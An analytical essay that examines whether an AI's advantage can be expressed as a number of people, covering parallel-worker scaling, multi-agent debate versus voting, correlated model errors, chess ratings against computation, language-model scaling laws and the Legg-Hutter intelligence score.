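| Ngo's usual superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | 8 billion, working for a year |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | Not stated | A tenth of the people's time or less | Tens of thousands of experts, working for ten years |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | A Nobel Prize winner, for each copy |
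| AI 2027's superhuman coder | 30 per human research engineer | 30 times as fast as the best engineer | The best engineer, for each copy |
| AI Futures Project's superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | The best humans at virtually all tasks |

### Tasks that people can't share, and groups that work badly

Two people can't choose a chess move twice as well as one, and 10,000 people may not choose it any better than the strongest player among them. Genewein and colleagues account for this by defining a "collective" by the best that a large group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. If people can't share a task, an AI outperforms 10,000 of them when it outperforms the best one.

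The same n can therefore represent very different achievements. Suppose ability at a task that people can't divide among themselves follows a bell curve. Someone who is one in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and someone who is one in 8 billion is about 6.3 above it. An AI that improved by 2.6 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average person and the best of 200, would go from beating 10,000 people to beating all 8 billion. But if the task is to check documents for errors, which people can easily divide, 8 billion people can check 800,000 times as many pages as 10,000 can. The AI would have to do 800,000 times as much work for the same increase in n.

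How well the group cooperates matters too. An AI that beats 10,000 people who cooperate badly hasn't shown much. Ngo's wording rules this out because the AI has to beat *any* group of n people, and Genewein and colleagues specify that their group is well coordinated. These requirements make both comparisons hypothetical. Nobody has seen 8 billion people work together on one problem, so we don't know how well they could do it. Testing an AI against even the smaller group on a single task would take 200,000 years of expert work, and Genewein and colleagues accept that their definition would make a completely impractical benchmark. Anyone who wants to estimate n has to compare the AI with small teams and then guess how much better a larger group would do, so the estimate depends on people as much as on the AI.

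AIs also have to cooperate, and they may be better at it than we are. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, reducing the need for layers of managers. However, groups of people do well partly because their members have different skills, and copies of one model might not get the same benefit. So 100,000 copies of an engineer-level model might do better than 100,000 engineers because they communicate so easily, or worse because they all make the same mistakes.

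### People who use AI themselves

Ngo doesn't say what tools the people may use. If they can use the AI they are competing with, it can never beat them, because they can always submit its answer as their own. At best it can draw, which happens when the people have nothing to add. So if people may use any AI they like, a definition based on beating them becomes the "human obsolescence" condition, which Genewein and colleagues rejected as a definition.

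The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, describes AIs that clearly outperform human researchers but are nowhere near making them obsolete. In June 2027 of the story, an AI company runs 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, and its algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. Without its human researchers, the company would make this progress half as fast, which is still about five times as fast as the people would make it alone.

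The Automated Coder milestone deals with this by comparing people without AI to AI without people. A company could run that comparison, at least for coding, although few would want to. For a whole research field, it is less clear which AI people should be allowed to use. Banning all AI excludes tools that people already use for ordinary work, while allowing last year's AI raises the threshold every year. The 2010 cut-off avoids both problems but makes the comparison artificial.

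### An AI that loses to a child

If an AI can beat 10,000 experts at one task but loses to a child at another, there is no obvious single value for n. Agent-1, another model in the AI Futures Project's scenario, is a milder case. Its knowledge covers more facts than any human's and almost every programming language, but it is bad at video games it hasn't played before, which many children can learn in an afternoon.

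How many people an AI can out-think depends on how the definition combines results across tasks. Suppose an AI beats 10,000 experts at 19 of 20 kinds of task and loses to a child at the last. It passes Ngo's test for n = 10,000, because he requires only "most" tasks. If the test required "virtually all" tasks, people could argue about whether 19 out of 20 is enough. If it required every task, the AI wouldn't be ahead of even one child. Using an average doesn't help much either. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, weighted toward simpler ones. They point out that two AIs with similar scores can be good at very different things.

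For most purposes, it matters more whether the AI's work depends on the task it is bad at. A drug company won't care if an AI that is a brilliant chemist can't play a new video game. But if the AI can't tell which experiments are worth doing, people will have to choose them, and the whole project may go only as fast as those people do. In the scenario, Agent-3 writes code superbly when it first appears, but its "research taste", the ability to decide what to study next, is weaker, and the company still needs its engineers to manage the AIs. Separate values of n for coding and research taste would explain this situation, unlike a single value for the whole AI.

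### Beating n people without n times the computing power

Saying that an AI beats n people describes its results. It doesn't imply that the AI has n times the computing power of a human brain, or that an AI with that much computing power would beat n people.

A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers faster than any number of people could without tools, even though its chip has far less computing power than any plausible estimate of the brain's. For this task, n is effectively unlimited, while the number of brain-equivalents is close to zero. The calculator is an extreme case because it has only one skill, but n can also exceed the number of brain-equivalents, to a lesser degree, for any AI whose methods suit a task better than ours.

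The reverse also happens. Genewein and colleagues observe that simply giving more computation to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from in a typical position, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. If we gave this program 8 billion times as much computation, it could look only

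log(8 × 10^9) ÷ log(35) ≈ 6.4

moves further, or about three for each side. A program with as many brain-equivalents as there are people could still lose to one good player, while a better-designed program on a laptop would win.

The scenario shows how far apart the counts can be even for one AI. When Agent-3 appears in March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That is the output of

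50,000 × 30 = 1.5 million

of the best coders, or 7.5 for each copy. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because other parts of the research can't keep up and extra coding is worth less and less. Someone could say that the company has 200,000 AI workers, that it has 1.5 million, or that it has as many as it would take to make its research four times as fast, which might be a different number again. None of these figures says how many brains' worth of computation the chips perform. These are a forecaster's estimates for an imaginary company, but a real one would have the same choice of numbers.

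People mix up results and computation when they make forecasts. *Four Phases of AGI* expects a wide gap between AI that can outcompete individuals and AI that can outcompete society, partly because of a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the performance of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2050. His forecast is about hardware, so even if the dates were exactly right, an AI might overtake humanity long before 2050 because it used its hardware better than brains do, or much later because its copies couldn't work together. Staff numbers at large companies are a better guide to the gap because they at least refer to groups that achieve something, but they don't show how much computation an AI would need to outdo those groups.

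Ngo deliberately leaves computing power out of his framework. He suggests that a more principled version would state what fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs, but he expects this to matter little in most cases because the hard part is usually building an AI that can do the task at all. Once one can, he thinks it will almost always need only a negligible fraction of that computing power. This may be right for a task that takes an expert an hour, but it is less convincing for a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which might well consist of an enormous number of copies.

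Suppose two AIs can each beat any 1,000 people who have a year to work on a problem, so they are at the same point on Ngo's surface. One needs all of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents to do this, and the other needs 1,000 of them. The first can work on one problem at a time, while the second could work on 15,000 at once if its owner had all the chips.

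## Whether more thinkers or more speed can make up for less ability

An AI that can work on 15,000 problems at once can't necessarily solve one of them 15,000 times as fast. So anyone who describes an AI's advantage as a number of people needs a way to convert between number, speed and ability. For example, they need to decide how many ordinary engineers are equivalent to one who works ten times as fast, or to one who can solve problems that the others can't.

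### How progress grows with the number of workers

Economists who study research often use a simple formula. If N equally able people work in parallel on one project, their progress, as a multiple of what one person would make, is

N^λ

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice the progress, and if it is 0, extra people add nothing. Real projects tend to fall in between, because people duplicate one another's work and have to wait for results that their colleagues haven't finished. With λ = 0.5, 100 workers make 100^0.5 = 10 times the progress of one.

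Speed has no such penalty. One worker who thinks 100 times as fast can make 100 times the progress, because nobody else duplicates the work and each step ends before the next begins. The 100 workers and the one fast worker are equal under the multiple view, but on this project the fast one gets ten times as much done. The advantage shrinks if the work involves waiting for something external, such as an experiment. If an ordinary worker spends a quarter of the time waiting, and nothing can shorten the wait, the fast worker is only 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75/100) ≈ 3.9 times as productive.

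The economist Charles Jones included λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, in a 1995 model of economic growth, but its value for human research is still uncertain. If a field hires ten times as many researchers and makes three times the progress, λ may be about 0.5, or it may be higher and the remaining problems harder. Data on progress alone can't separate the two explanations.

AI agents (models that carry out a task by themselves over many steps) are easier to study, since a researcher can give the same task to one agent and then to several. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarizes an analysis of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, so each agent in the swarm used about half as many as the single agent. Because the four ran in parallel, they could in theory finish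 in half the time, which is what the formula gives for λ = 0.5. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. He had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

Data from OpenAI give a much lower figure. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If we treat tokens as workers, λ is log(1.6) ÷ log(124), or about 0.1. This probably reflects limits on experiments more than limits on cooperation, because experiments need chips and OpenAI's supply of chips grew far less than 124-fold.

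The value of λ affects how an owner should use a data centre. In the first section's example, spreading each copy over sixteen chips made it 6.5 times as fast, left a sixteenth as many copies and cut the total output to about 40 per cent. For a single project, the change multiplies progress by

6.5 ÷ 16^λ

which is 1.6 if λ is 0.5 and 0.93 if λ is 0.7. The two arrangements are equally good at λ ≈ 0.67. Below that, the owner finishes the project sooner by giving up more than half of the data centre's output, and a headcount based on total output would rank the arrangements the wrong way round.

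The formula can't hold for every N, because some steps have to follow others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms on tasks modelled on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and an agent can start a step only after finishing the steps it builds on. The work in each step rises evenly from 1 unit in the top layer to 10 in the deepest, so a chain from top to bottom takes 17 × 5.5 = 93.5 units. Most steps are in the upper layers, so the average step takes about 4 units and the whole task about 3,000. A swarm could therefore finish the task at most about 3,000 ÷ 93.5 ≈ 32 times as fast as one agent. With λ = 0.5, the formula reaches that limit at about 1,000 agents. The swarm can't skip the deep steps, because in tasks of this size the best result lies, on average, 94 per cent of the way down. Faster agents would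 still help, since they would get through the chain sooner.

### Tasks that add up, and tasks that depend on one person

The psychologist Ivan Steiner pointed out in 1972 that a group's results depend on how the task combines its members' work. Checking documents is additive, since each person's pages count towards the total. A puzzle with an obvious solution needs only one person to find it, so the best member decides. A machine that fails if any part fails depends on its weakest link. The numbers behave very differently as the group grows:

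| Task | Formula | 1 worker | 10 workers | 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 20 pages an hour each | 20 × N | 20 pages | 200 pages | 2,000 pages |
| Finding a solution, if each has a 10% chance | 1 − 0.9^N | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| Making N parts that must all work, if each is right 99% of the time | 0.99^N | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The number of workers is a good measure of how much the page-checkers can do. On the puzzle, the second ten workers add less than the first ten, and the group has to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. Dividing the work on the machine among more people doesn't make any of them more careful, and every new part is one more that could fail.

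Many tasks depend on the best idea but also involve work that a group can divide. In chess, for example, a group can split up the analysis needed to find the best move. This is roughly what happened in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game against the rest of the world over the internet.

### Groups of people against individuals

Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, describe how four young players, including Krush, advised people around the world on each vote in a game against Kasparov. The World team played the move with the most votes, and each side had about a day per move. The game began on 21 June 1999, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. According to Microsoft, which organised the game, its website attracted more than 3 million visitors from over 75 countries. Most only watched, and the usual estimate is that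 about 50,000 people voted.

The 50,000 people lost to Kasparov, but they came much closer than a typical member would have alone. On chess's Elo rating scale, someone 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)), or about 9 per cent, and most of the voters must have been much further than that below Kasparov. People analysed variations in a public forum, often with chess programs, and voters usually followed Krush's recommendation, so the World team was more like a research team with a good editor than an average of 50,000 opinions. This was also only one game, Kasparov could read the forum, and the slow pace gave the team time to organise.

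Averaging works better when people estimate a quantity, because their errors can cancel. At a country fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1 per cent of the true weight of 1,198 pounds. *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments* (Kurvers and colleagues, 2016) combined doctors' separate diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. The combined diagnosis beat the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best doctor alone did better when their accuracy differed too much. More judgements can therefore make up for a small gap in ability, but adding poor judges to a good one makes the result worse unless their judgements count for less.

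Psychologists disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A group's general ability across tasks correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members took turns speaking more evenly and were better at reading emotions.

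Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got nearly the opposite result in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no clear difference. A later analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, and again found that the way a group collaborated mattered more than its members' skill. Woolley's side has more data, but groups this small can't show whether thousands of workers could collaborate as well.

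### Letting one model try many times

The simplest way to use many copies of an AI is to give them all the same question without letting them communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examines results from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and the most common of five answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

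A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a computer can check the answers, one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is enough. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model real programming problems whose solutions they could test automatically. It solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts. The best systems of the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising with more attempts, but voting stopped improving after a few hundred because it often failed to pick out the correct answers the model had found.

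Repeated attempts do provide an exchange rate between number and ability, but it depends on the problem. Suppose a strong model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time and a weak one solves it once in 1,000 attempts. The weak model needs

log(0.05) ÷ log(0.999) ≈ 3,000

attempts to have the same chance, so 3,000 weak workers equal one strong worker. On a problem where the weak model succeeds once in a billion attempts, they equal a thousandth of a thousandth of one. And if it never succeeds, like Vinge's speeded-up dog, no number of copies is enough. "One better worker is worth 3,000 ordinary ones" is therefore meaningless until somebody says at what.

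### Letting copies talk to each other

Debate between copies of an AI can produce less accurate answers than a simple vote. In the results from Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was 67.0 per cent accurate, and debate between five copies raised this to 71.5 per cent. A vote on the answers the five copies had given before the debate scored 74.7 per cent and used less computing power.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how this can happen. In each round of discussion, some agents with wrong answers correct them and some with right answers change their minds. If p is the share who are right, a is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, one round changes p by

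(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative whenever p is above a ÷ (a + b). Say that a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent. If half of the agents start out right, a round of discussion adds 5 percentage points. If three quarters start out right, it takes away 2.5, even though each wrong agent is twice as likely to change its mind as each right one. On these assumptions, discussion helps agents that find a task hard and hurts those that are already good at it.

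Debate is also expensive because each agent reads what the others wrote. With K agents and T rounds, it costs as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (the rest being the question). For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote of 20, but many studies compare it with a single attempt.

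*PACE* audits nine studies and finds that, of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over repeated attempts by one agent. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated attempts or a matched budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Across three families of models, one agent did as well as or better than several. They argue that a message can't contain more information about the answer than its writer had, so passing work between agents can lose information but not create it.

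Some results favour groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than repeated attempts with voting on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, using about the same computation. "Mixture-of-agents", in which models read and combine the answers of an earlier layer of models, scored 2.7 points higher than voting. On the same test, *PACE* found that debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens. Differences this small could easily depend on the model or the set-up. Neither result suggests that similar models become much more able as a group by conferring.

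Groups of agents do better than a single agent when one agent can't handle all the information it needs. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, whose multi-agent version uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. One agent would have to keep all that text in its context (the text a model can take into account at once), and models perform worse when their contexts are very long. Tran and Kiela likewise expect several agents to become competitive with a single agent when the single agent uses its context poorly.

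It also helps if a task splits into parts, especially if a computer can check them. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs with proofs that they are correct, and divides each proof into subgoals for different agents. Up to about 1,200 calls to the model, giving one copy of the system more calls worked better than starting a second, independent copy. For agents that worked in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls, so dividing the work let a single attempt make good use of roughly 55 times as much computation.

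*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) asks a related question, whether to spend a fixed budget on one stronger agent or many weaker ones. The arithmetic is short if the agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right only slightly more often than wrong. A majority vote's accuracy then depends on each agent's margin over chance multiplied by √N. Suppose the margin grows as computation to the power β. Splitting the budget N ways multiplies the margin by N^(−β) and the benefit of voting by N^0.5, so the total effect is

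N^(0.5 − β)

and many agents win only if β is below 0.5, meaning that extra computation does relatively little for a single agent. This assumes that the agents make independent mistakes, which copies of one model often don't.

### Shared memory and shared mistakes

One objection is that AIs should be able to cooperate better than people do, and better than the AIs in these experiments did. Genewein and colleagues list some of the advantages AIs have. Identical copies can pass on exactly what they have learned, and can also share the parameter updates that each one's experience would produce. An owner could train one specialist and run as many copies as the job required. Copies may also have the same goal, which would avoid the office politics that slow human organisations.

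AIs are also getting better at organising themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as companies, but now thinks AI can simply learn to organise work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of dividing and combining research effort as a technology in its own right. It argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, effort or this technology, so improving the technology would raise λ. The best example so far may be OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The introduction to Naam's essay notes that many people credit the solution to a large swarm, reportedly of 10,000 agents. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, that many agents would do in a day what one agent does in 100 to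 630 days. Naam still doubts that swarms help much with the hardest problems, where he thinks the gains from extra agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether.

Agents with the same goal may still fail to pool what they know. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence available to all four favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that favoured the right one. After a discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. In the failed runs, the agents that had the additional facts didn't persuade the rest. This weakness isn't permanent, since one model, Mythos 5, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time.

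The owner could solve that problem by giving every copy all the evidence, but then the copies would have less reason to disagree, and their mistakes would be more alike. Suppose N copies each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 copies with ρ = 0.1, this is about 10. For a million copies it is still 10, because the formula approaches 1/ρ. Debate doesn't remove an error that all the copies share, and it may make them more confident in it.

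Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even if different companies had built them. Copies of a single model are presumably even more alike, though an owner can vary their instructions or give them different evidence. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together.

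Good coordination makes a group of AIs faster at work its members can already do, but it helps much less with a mistake that every member makes. A company that wants its AIs to catch one another's errors may do better with ten different models than with ten thousand copies of one.

### When a headcount is informative

The data centre with 100,000 copies of an engineer-level model could be worth almost any number of engineers, depending on the job:

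| Job | What 100,000 copies achieve |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in 100,000 unrelated programs | The work of 100,000 engineers |
| Finishing one large project sooner, with λ of 0.5 to 0.7 | 316 to 3,162 times the speed of one engineer, unless a chain of dependent steps sets a lower limit |
| Solving a checkable problem, with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain success, for which about 3,000 copies would have been enough |
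| Solving a checkable problem, with a success rate of 1 in 10 billion | A chance of 1 in 100,000 |
| Estimating how long a project will take, with ρ = 0.1 | The accuracy of 10 independent estimates |

The number 100,000 describes only the first job well, where the work divides into separate pieces, each copy can do a piece by itself, and mistakes in one piece don't spoil the others. A lot of paid work is like this, including much of customer service, translation and routine programming. A headcount is more useful than a threshold for forecasting how many such jobs AI could do.

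A multiple of human-equivalent computing power is much less useful for forecasting when AI will make a particular discovery. The timing depends on how likely one copy is to succeed and whether anybody can recognise the answer, and improving the model can matter more than adding any realistic number of chips. If a new model raised the success rate on the fourth job from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, the same data centre, running the same number of copies, would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

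## How ability rises with computing power, and on what scale

Making a better model usually takes more computing power, just as running more copies does. If ten times the computing power made an AI ten times as intelligent, the number of chips would measure both the AI's ability and how many copies could run. Chess is a good place to test this because it has a widely accepted rating scale and decades of results from machines with very different amounts of computing power.

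### Chess ratings and computation

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program, Belle, against each other, with some looking more moves ahead than others. Each extra move of lookahead, counting each player's moves separately, added about 200 Elo points on average, and less at the greatest depths. A program that examines every variation needs 35 times as much computation per extra move, but a well-designed one can skip most variations and needs only about six times as much. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of computation added about 77 points. The usual rule of thumb is a little lower, at 50 to 70 points.

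At 60 points per doubling, the rule gives a good account of how machines overtook the world champion. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second in 1983 and had a rating of about 2,250. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million, or 1,250 times as many. That is 10.3 doublings, and

2,250 + 10.3 × 60 ≈ 2,870

is slightly above Kasparov's rating of about 2,800. (The fit is partly luck, since Deep Blue also had better software.)

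Ten times the computation is 3.3 doublings, or about 200 points. The Elo formula turns those points into an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win:

| Extra computation | Rating gain | Expected score against the old version | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 10,000 times | 800 | 99% | 100 |

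The rating rises by the same amount from each row to the next, while the last column rises in proportion to the square root of the computation. A strong club player has a rating of about 2,000 and a world champion about 2,800. A program would need 10,000 times as much computation to gain those 800 points. The champion's rating is also 40 per cent higher, and the champion would score 100 game points for every one the club player scored. No single one of these figures is the correct measure of how much better the champion is at chess. The 40 per cent is the least informative, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary and adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would not change any prediction.

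For anyone who cared about the championship, a threshold was more useful than any of these numbers. Machines had improved fairly steadily for decades. Kasparov still won a match against Deep Blue in 1996, but he lost the rematch a year later. This supports the threshold view in that consequences can change abruptly, but it gives no reason to think that ability jumped.

The best programs now gain much less from a doubling of computing power when they play one another, because most of their games are draws. A program can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes, however much computing power it has.

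### Language models and the logarithm of resources

Language models have no opponent, so researchers score them on how well they predict text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. The average loss over a body of text is the log-perplexity. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

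If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent and the later model 47 per cent. That seems a modest improvement. But the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so over 100 tokens a difference of 0.15 per token makes the right passage

e^(0.15 × 100) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million

times as probable. As in chess, a small step on one scale is an enormous one on another.

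In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05:

loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that developers rely on this regularity. They train a series of small models, fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before committing a year of computing time to it. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of text that nobody could predict, such as which name a novelist will choose for a character.

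A power law with such a small exponent looks much like a logarithm. If the loss starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases in computing power lower it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71, which are nearly equal steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the logarithm as a general rule in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

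Under Altman's rule, ten times the resources adds a fixed amount of intelligence rather than multiplying it by ten. But Altman also wrote that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit. If every unit made the AI ten times as valuable, value would be proportional to resources, as someone who counts chips assumes. Super-exponential growth would eventually be faster. So if both of Altman's claims are right, ten times the chips could be worth more than ten times as much, and we can learn little from the first claim alone about whether a bigger AI is worth its cost. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in computation may produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between.

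The rule holds only if "resources" also includes better methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Chips alone are unlikely to have made progress seven times as fast, especially since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Part of the change may be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

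### Jumps that depend on the measure

Although loss falls smoothly, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported sudden jumps in what language models can do. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

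Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

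| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump mostly disappeared. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

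Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that a jump on a test isn't evidence of a jump inside the model, and their result weakens the claim that ability jumps. But all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate. A bank has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For these tasks the second column matters more, so a smooth gain in ability produces a sudden gain in usefulness.

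Researchers have since become better at forecasting scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that on several popular tests the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget if the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a two-step method that first predicts a general score, such as an Elo rating, from computation or release date, and then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that score into a predicted test result. Neither method is much use for forecasting an ability that nobody has yet written a test for.

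Scores near the top of an S-shaped curve are as misleading as scores near the bottom. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4 per cent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93 per cent, which makes the last gain look tiny. From these scores alone, a reader might conclude that AI leapt ahead in 2023 and then almost stopped improving.

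*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests on one scale. Each model gets an ability and each test a difficulty, and the difference between them predicts the model's score along an S-shaped curve, much as the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. Epoch AI finds that the ability of the best models rises by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because the scale's zero is set by convention, as it is in Elo, models can be compared by the difference between their abilities but not by the ratio.

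One popular measure, the time horizon, has a real zero. The evaluator METR estimates it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Because horizons are lengths of time, one model's can be ten times another's. When Epoch AI compared four measures of progress in 2026, it first took the logarithm of the horizon to make the trend roughly straight. The same progress was therefore roughly exponential when measured in hours. Three of the four measures showed progress speeding up, which is a more robust finding than the shape of any one curve.

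### An average over every computable task

All these scales depend on which tests somebody chose. The Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, avoids the choice by including every task a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect on a task. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, so each additional bit halves a task's weight. A task that takes 110 bits to describe has 2^10 = 1,024 times less weight than one that takes 100. The idea is Occam's razor: an agent that expects simple patterns will do well across the whole range.

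The Legg–Hutter score places every possible agent, from a thermostat upwards, on one continuous scale. Genewein and colleagues use the name Universal AI for the theoretical agent at the top, which gets the best possible average score. The scale has no natural break below that point, so any threshold for superintelligence would be chosen for convenience.

The score doesn't support measuring an AI's advantage as a multiple of human-equivalent computing power either. With Legg and Hutter's weights, it can't exceed 1, so if a person scored 0.2, nothing could score more than five times as high, however many chips it had. The formula doesn't include an agent's computing power.

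Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to run every shorter program and see whether any simulates the same task. Some of these programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Researchers can approximate the score by sampling random short programs, but the result depends on the programming language, because a task with a short description in one language may need a long one in another.

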